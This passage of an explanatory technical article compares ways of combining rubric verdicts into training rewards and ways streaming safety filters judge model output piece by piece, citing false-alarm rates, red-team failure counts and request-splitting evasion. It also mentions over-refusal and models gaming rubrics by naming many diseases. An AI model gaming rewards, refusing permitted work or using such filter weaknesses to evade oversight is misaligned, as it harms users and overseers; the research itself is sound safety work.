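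A developer can also make only the essential criteria mandatory, instead of grouping all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum. In the warfarin example, making the warning essential would reduce the long answer's score from 0.7 to 0.

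Models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 tests than models trained only on the correctness of the final answer. But the new training added the whole rubric and other changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

A milder approach gives essential criteria priority without making them mandatory. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), an answer that satisfies more hard rules always beats one that satisfies fewer, and softer principles only break ties. A sum can produce the same ranking. If the principles are worth at most 100 points together, each hard rule only needs to be worth 101. Satisfying the principles then can't make up for breaking a hard rule, but satisfying another hard rule can.

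Gates can also prevent learning under GRPO, which trains a model on differences in reward between responses to the same request. If every response fails the gate, the model learns nothing from that request. When the researchers in the medical experiment merged all the groups into one that an answer either passed or failed, about two thirds of the sets of responses had identical rewards.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of which criteria depend on which. Credit for using evidence well should depend on whether the facts are right, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. In Dancy's terms, the accuracy of the facts is an enabler.

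Their method works with probabilities. Let p be the judge's estimate that an answer meets a criterion, and q the estimate that it meets the prerequisite. A number λ sets how much credit survives if the prerequisite fails:

adjusted estimate = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when a criterion applies only if its condition holds. Suppose an answer seems to use evidence well (p = 0.9), but its facts are probably wrong (q = 0.1). With a strong prerequisite, the adjusted estimate is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. The final score is a weighted sum of the adjusted estimates, so a criterion's contribution can depend on how likely its prerequisite is to be met.

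Lv and colleagues compared this with a plain sum and with hard gates that remove all credit when a prerequisite fails. These are average scores on tests of medical advice, writing and legal questions:

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependence graph | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum here, while grouping had done better in the medical experiment. One reason may be that judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict at a gate can discard several correct ones. The two experiments also measured different things. HealthBench, which supplied the medical part of these averages, adds up points for separate criteria. In the September experiment, that kind of score rose while appropriateness fell, so the graph's large gains don't establish that its answers were more appropriate.

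Multiplication is another way to stop one merit from making up for the lack of another. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. For requests that raise safety concerns, one reward model scores how helpful the response is, h, and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, s. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

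r = h × s

If the reward were the sum of helpfulness and safety (h + s), a useless but safe refusal (0 + 1) would score the same as a very helpful answer that seriously broke the policy (1 + 0). When the two scores are multiplied instead, both responses get zero and a safe response with h = 0.6 gets 0.6, so a response must be both safe and useful to get any reward. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives when the model can't do what the user asked.

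Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the electrical details needed to set off a firework mixture from a distance. An earlier model, o3, answered fully when the wording was neutral and refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but suggested safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. When a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, the version trained on the product of the two scores was safer than the version trained to refuse. The two were about equally safe on clearly malicious requests. The first version's safe answers were also more helpful. This is good evidence for judging the response instead of the request, but OpenAI didn't compare the product with a sum of the same two scores.

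The product also doesn't require dividing the response into parts. Each reward model scores the whole final response, so a harmful combination of harmless sentences can still lower the safety score if the model detects it.

### Paying twice for one merit

Overlapping criteria can credit an answer several times for the same thing. In theory, Brown's corrected rule for adding claims solves this by subtracting the overlap. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem affects rubrics. In one example, two answers discuss whether to keep longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks, while the other makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. With equal weights, the recommendation wins even though it is less informative. In another example, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because the wrong answer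 has a heading and a friendly closing.

Their solution is to have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and pick the more important one, then calculate the weights that best fit these comparisons. They report that on six benchmarks this ranks answers more accurately than equal weights do. The method handles the heading and the friendly closing well, because the model can rank both below the right answer. It handles overlap less well. If two criteria measure the same thing, neither is more important, so both get the same weight and the answer still gets credit twice.

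Removing the overlap when writing the rubric is safer. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, requires each criterion to check one thing, with no overlap between criteria, and the full set to cover the whole correct answer. This prevents double-counting, but the criteria can still interact, as the two sentences about ibuprofen do.

Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. Some judges score their confidence that an answer meets a criterion, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that the gap between average scores for answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't varies by criterion. If a judge's average score rises by 20 when an answer meets one criterion and by 5 when it meets another, the first has four times the influence. But when they rescaled the scores to make the gaps equal, the share of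 answer sets the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching a small gap magnifies the random errors in its scores, and a large gap is sometimes a sign that the judge can check that criterion reliably.

### How much the rule matters without training

Qian, Chen and colleagues found in *From Structure to Validity* (October 2026) that the rule for combining verdicts into a score makes little difference once the criteria and verdicts are fixed. They took questions with criteria written by experts and had two judges decide which criteria each answer met. They then combined each judge's verdicts in four ways, with or without grouping the criteria under broader headings and using one of two methods to set the weights. The four rules picked the better of two answers between 72.2% and 73.2% of the time with one judge, and between 71.3% and 73.3% with the other. The researchers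 conclude that developers should concentrate on designing better criteria.

All four rules were kinds of weighted average, so the study didn't test gates, products or rules that require every criterion to be met. It also compared the rules only on existing answers, not in training, where a model can learn strategies such as naming dozens of diseases. This would explain why the choice of rule made little difference here but a large one in the medical experiment.

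Qian and colleagues also found that judges often get individual criteria wrong. They altered correct answers so that each violated exactly one criterion, then asked the two judges which criteria each answer failed. The judges gave exactly the right list only 27% and 34% of the time. Telling them which broader heading each criterion belonged to raised these figures by three to four percentage points. With verdicts this unreliable, a rule that gives no credit after a single failure will wrongly deny credit to many good answers, while a sum partly evens out the errors.

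### The case for judging one criterion at a time

Hosking and colleagues suspected that annotators' first impressions of a text shaped their scores for each kind of error. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it and related effects in language models as a reason to have the judge consider each criterion separately.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) adds a mathematical argument that an overall verdict gives less information about each criterion than judging that criterion directly. Suppose a judge compares two stories, and the difference in originality determines a share α of its overall preference. If neither story is a clear favorite, the overall verdict gives about α² times as much information about originality as comparing the stories on originality alone. With ten equally important criteria, α is 1/10,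 so the overall verdict gives about a hundredth of the information.

The argument assumes that the judge's overall preference depends on a weighted sum of the differences on each criterion. If quality is such a sum, separate verdicts are more informative. But the assumption leaves out anything a judge could notice only by considering the criteria together, such as an original idea that ruins the plot. The theorem therefore supports judging criteria separately where they don't interact much, but it can't show how much they interact.

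The training method built on this argument compares stories on each criterion separately. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so the reward is still a weighted sum. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

The method also worked on medical questions, using 13 general criteria instead of a separate list for each question. On the HealthBench criteria that doctors had agreed on, the model's score improved by 25.4%, compared with 7.5% for a model trained on one overall rating. This is nearly the opposite of the September result, where summing halved the score on criteria of this kind and an overall rating did better. The 13 criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they were probably much closer to what the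 test measured. A model also has fewer chances to collect points by mentioning things with 13 general criteria than with a list of 30 specific items.

Even so, when Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot or character, the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, although the models kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps. The method therefore adds a new criterion after about 100 steps.

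## Can a content filter judge a response one piece at a time?

Unlike a judge with a rubric, a content filter usually can't wait for the finished answer. Chat services show text to users as the model writes it, so a filter that reads only complete responses can flag harmful text only after the user has seen it. The service could hold each response until the check is done, but then every user would wait because of a few bad answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe this tradeoff in *From Judgment to Interference*.

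Streaming filters judge a response while the model is still writing it. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the usual procedure. After each token, the filter uses the request and everything written so far to label that token safe or unsafe. The first unsafe label stops the response. The main weakness is that the filter can't take into account what the model would have written next.

### How much of the exchange the filter reads

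Suppose the model tells the user on warfarin that ibuprofen works well for headaches, and then warns against combining the two drugs. The right verdict on the ibuprofen sentence depends on what else the filter has read:

| What the filter reads | Verdict on "Ibuprofen works well for headaches" |
|---|---|
| That sentence alone | Harmless, since it is true and doesn't mention warfarin |
| The request and the text so far | Dangerous if the warning hasn't come yet, harmless if it came first |
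| The request and the complete response | Harmless, because the response includes the warning |

A filter that checks each sentence separately would also miss the paracetamol overdose spread over three recommendations, and it might block a quotation that the next sentence refutes.

A filter that reads everything so far solves part of this problem, because it can catch the overdose when the third recommendation arrives. But its verdict now depends on the order of the sentences, and it may stop the model just before the warning. It also can't tell that a warning is missing until the response ends, because the model could still add one.

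### One flag is enough

When researchers test streaming filters, they usually count a response as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains. If the filter gives each segment a risk score, this means comparing the highest score, rather than the sum, with a threshold. A response can therefore pass with ten segments just below the threshold, and good advice elsewhere in a response can't offset one segment above it.

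Under this rule, false alarms accumulate. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent. The chance that it blocks a harmless response of 100 segments is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 1,000 segments, the chance is 63%. To block only 0.1% of harmless 100-segment responses, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one segment in 100,000.

Real errors are correlated. A filter that rereads the text so far is checking nearly the same text each time, so if it is right at one check, it will probably be right at the next. If the errors always occurred together, the filter would still block only 0.1% of harmless responses. The real figure lies between that and the figure for independent errors, and we have to measure it.

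In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several filters after every sentence of a response. The table shows results on StreamSafe, their own test set. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well a filter that reads complete responses catches the harmful ones and avoids false alarms.

| Filter | F1 on complete responses | Harmless responses flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 45.4% |
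| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 7.4% |

On the StreamSafe test set, three filters that did well on complete responses flagged about half of the harmless ones when they judged them sentence by sentence. GPT-5.5 avoided most of these false alarms, but it caught only 31% of the harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 52% for Qwen3Guard. StreamSafe is especially hard because it includes the model's reasoning before the answer, where the model may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it. On another test set, WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard flagged only 7.9% of the harmless responses.

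### Running totals and running estimates

A filter can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag. Li and colleagues count the tokens their filter labels harmful and stop the response when the count reaches k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of blocked responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

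A running total like this penalizes longer responses. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, independently, and stops the response at the fourth flag. It would stop about 2% of harmless responses that are 100 tokens long and 99% of those that are 1,000 tokens long. The longer responses are just as harmless, but they contain more tokens that the filter can wrongly flag.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead requires two flags in a row, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. This prevents isolated errors from adding up over a long response. It helps less when one misleading phrase causes errors on several neighboring tokens.

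A filter can also keep a running estimate of how harmful the exchange is and revise it with each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight. Suppose each new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest token's score. A single token scoring 1 among zeros raises the estimate to only 0.1, after which it falls back toward zero. Seven such tokens in a row raise it above 0.5. Length alone doesn't raise the estimate, but a longer response has more opportunities for high-scoring tokens to cluster by chance.

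If the service stops the response as soon as the estimate passes a threshold, it is again applying a maximum, this time to the running estimates. The estimate could have fallen again if the model had gone on to write a warning, but the service usually can't reverse a decision to stop.

### Where the token labels come from

To train a filter on individual tokens, developers need examples of harmful tokens. But "tea," which is harmless in most sentences, is part of the harm in "Pour the poison into his tea." The methods for labeling tokens therefore rely on judgments about longer passages.

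Li and colleagues started with 43,628 responses that already had a label for the whole response. A language model split each response into sentences and labeled each sentence. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none. In each harmful sentence, they labeled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. "Pour", "poison" and "tea" would get the label, while "the" and "into" would not.

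They kept 29,082 responses. The counts imply that they dropped 1,227 of the 14,064 harmful responses and 13,319 of the 29,564 harmless ones. So if one flagged sentence were enough to make a response harmful, the sentence labels would have classified 45% of the harmless responses as harmful. Some of these labels were probably too strict, because the instructions told the model to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones. But we would also expect the dropped responses to include those whose harmless sentences do harm together, and those whose alarming sentences are made harmless by the rest of the response. The dropped responses are in neither the training data nor the test data.

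The filter performed very well on the remaining responses. Its average F1 for harmful and harmless responses was between 95.6 and 97.9, depending on its size, and it read only 18% of a harmful response on average before stopping it. Ordinary classifiers that read complete responses scored between 92.8 and 98.2. When the researchers applied the largest of these classifiers to unfinished text, its score fell to 78.6 and it flagged 37% of the harmless responses. These results are good evidence that a streaming filter needs training on unfinished text, but weaker evidence that a filter can judge responses piece by piece, because the researchers had removed the cases where judgments of the sentences conflicted with the judgment of the whole response.

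Their training method also builds in the assumption that a harmful response must contain a harmful token. If h is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest probability for any token, training tries to raise this quantity:

1 − h + h × m

When h is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the quantity is only 0.28. The filter can raise it by labeling a token as harmful or by labeling the whole response as harmless. Both labels are wrong if the harm comes only from the combination of tokens.

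Li and colleagues had also tried asking a model to delete as few words as possible to make a harmful response harmless, then labeling the deleted words as harmful. This is close to measuring a word's marginal contribution, because the label depends on what the response would be like without the word. They found the labels unreliable, and a filter trained on them scored 92.8, compared with 97.9 for the same filter trained on content words.

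Qwen3Guard's developers looked for the point where a response becomes unsafe. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models wrote possible endings, and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses judged the results. If it found at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix was a candidate. Another model then judged the prefix on its own. The second check was needed because an opening such as "Here is how to pick a lock:" may usually lead to harmful text without being harmful yet. The first token to pass both tests marks the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label, even in a harmless sentence.

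The streaming version scored only about two F1 points lower than the version that reads complete responses. Human annotators often disagreed about individual tokens, so the developers tested the streaming version's timing on sentences. In about 86% of 813 responses, it first flagged harm in the sentence where people had said the harm began. When responses included the model's reasoning, the filter caught the harm within the first 128 tokens only about 67% of the time.

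*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from labels for whole responses and gradually works out targets for individual tokens during training. Cunningham and colleagues also use one label for a whole exchange, but give more weight to the tokens their filter scores as most suspicious. To explain why, they describe two exchanges that begin identically, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the filter toward estimating a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The weighting lets the filter score the opening as harmless and learn from the part where the exchanges differ.

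*SentGuard* and *PGuard* rely less on a verdict about the finished response. In *SentGuard*, Yu and colleagues label partial responses that end at a sentence boundary, while *PGuard* uses labels for segments within a complete text. With training on partial responses, SentGuard caught 89% of harmful WildGuardTest responses within two sentences, up from 61% without it. SentGuard's false-alarm rate averaged 7.4% across five test sets. But even these labels depend on the surrounding text, so they don't measure how harmful a sentence or segment is on its own.

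*PGuard* also provides evidence that keeping track of earlier text helps a filter. One version classifies each position separately, using the language model's internal signals, which already reflect the preceding words. Other versions also carry forward a summary of those signals. On eight tests of responses, carrying the summary forward raised average F1 from 81.5 to 84.5–85.8 with one language model and from 79.5 to 83.3–86.0 with another.

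### Reading the request and the response together

"Yes, that's fine" is harmless in reply to most questions but dangerous in reply to "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin?" A filter that checks only responses can't distinguish these cases. People who want harmful help can also split a request into pieces that each look innocent.

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate filters for the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of that system's weakness to judging the two separately. The company replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the response in batches as the model writes it. The classifier can interpret each batch in light of the request and the text so far, but not the text still to come.

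Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to try to get past the filters, and counted it as a serious failure when one method produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost of the filter | Serious failures per 100,000 test queries |
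|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 100 | 1.87 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.89 |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.88 |
| Internal probe, then a combined verdict | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.51 |

Reading the exchange as a whole roughly halved both refusals and serious failures. Context probably explains some of this improvement, but the exchange classifier also checked responses with a larger model than the old output filter used. The failure rates are also uncertain because they are based on 13 failures with the separate filters and only two with the exchange classifier.

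The last two systems save compute by running a stronger classifier only when a lighter one finds something suspicious. In the final system, the lighter filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the language model has already computed. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged exchanges ended in a refusal. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable because an alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal.

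Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in the 2025 tests. Compared with the 0.073% for separate filters in the table, the drop is about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the single exchange classifier did, but it costs much less to run. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

These refusal rates are not a fair comparison of accuracy, because Anthropic's filters cover a narrow group of dangers in ordinary traffic, while SentGuard covers eight categories of harm and its test sets include many borderline cases. On ordinary text conversations, *PGuard*'s versions, which cover a wide range of categories, intercepted between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses on average.

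### What piecewise filters do well

The clearest advantage of checking a response in pieces is speed. SentGuard holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues estimate that pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average response, which has 160 tokens in 16 pieces and takes 36 milliseconds per piece to check. Checking while the model writes would add only 36 milliseconds, at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. Stopping harmful responses early also saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test set.

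A streaming filter also avoids processing the same text repeatedly. If a filter designed for complete responses checks a 320-token response after every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens. A filter that stores its earlier results processes only 320. A probe uses even less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

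A piecewise filter can also give a reviewer something specific to check. If it flags a sentence as a privacy violation, the reviewer can see whether the sentence reveals an address. Flags on single tokens are less useful for this. Li and colleagues found that their filter responded to conjunctions such as "However" when these introduced a turn toward harmful content. The conjunction is a reasonable warning sign, but a reviewer who saw only that word would learn nothing about the harm.

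Of the harmful responses *PGuard* caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. A flag that early must often be partly a prediction based on the request and the opening words. It may justify interrupting the model, but it doesn't show that the user has already read something harmful.

When a filter interrupts the model, the model can try again instead of refusing the request. Qwen3Guard's developers combined their streaming filter with a method that holds back 40 tokens, deletes unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. They tested it on a small model with requests designed to produce harmful answers. The share of responses that an AI judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and quality scores rose from 50.0 to 66.4. The method delayed the output by an average of 70 tokens. A false alarm may therefore delay the answer briefly instead of blocking it. If the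 filter flags the recommendation of ibuprofen, for example, the model can try again and put the warning first.

Retrying doesn't help if the filter never flags anything, which may happen when an answer recommends ibuprofen and ends without a needed warning. A service can catch the omission by holding back the last sentence while a filter checks the complete response along with the request, but the user will already have seen everything before that sentence.
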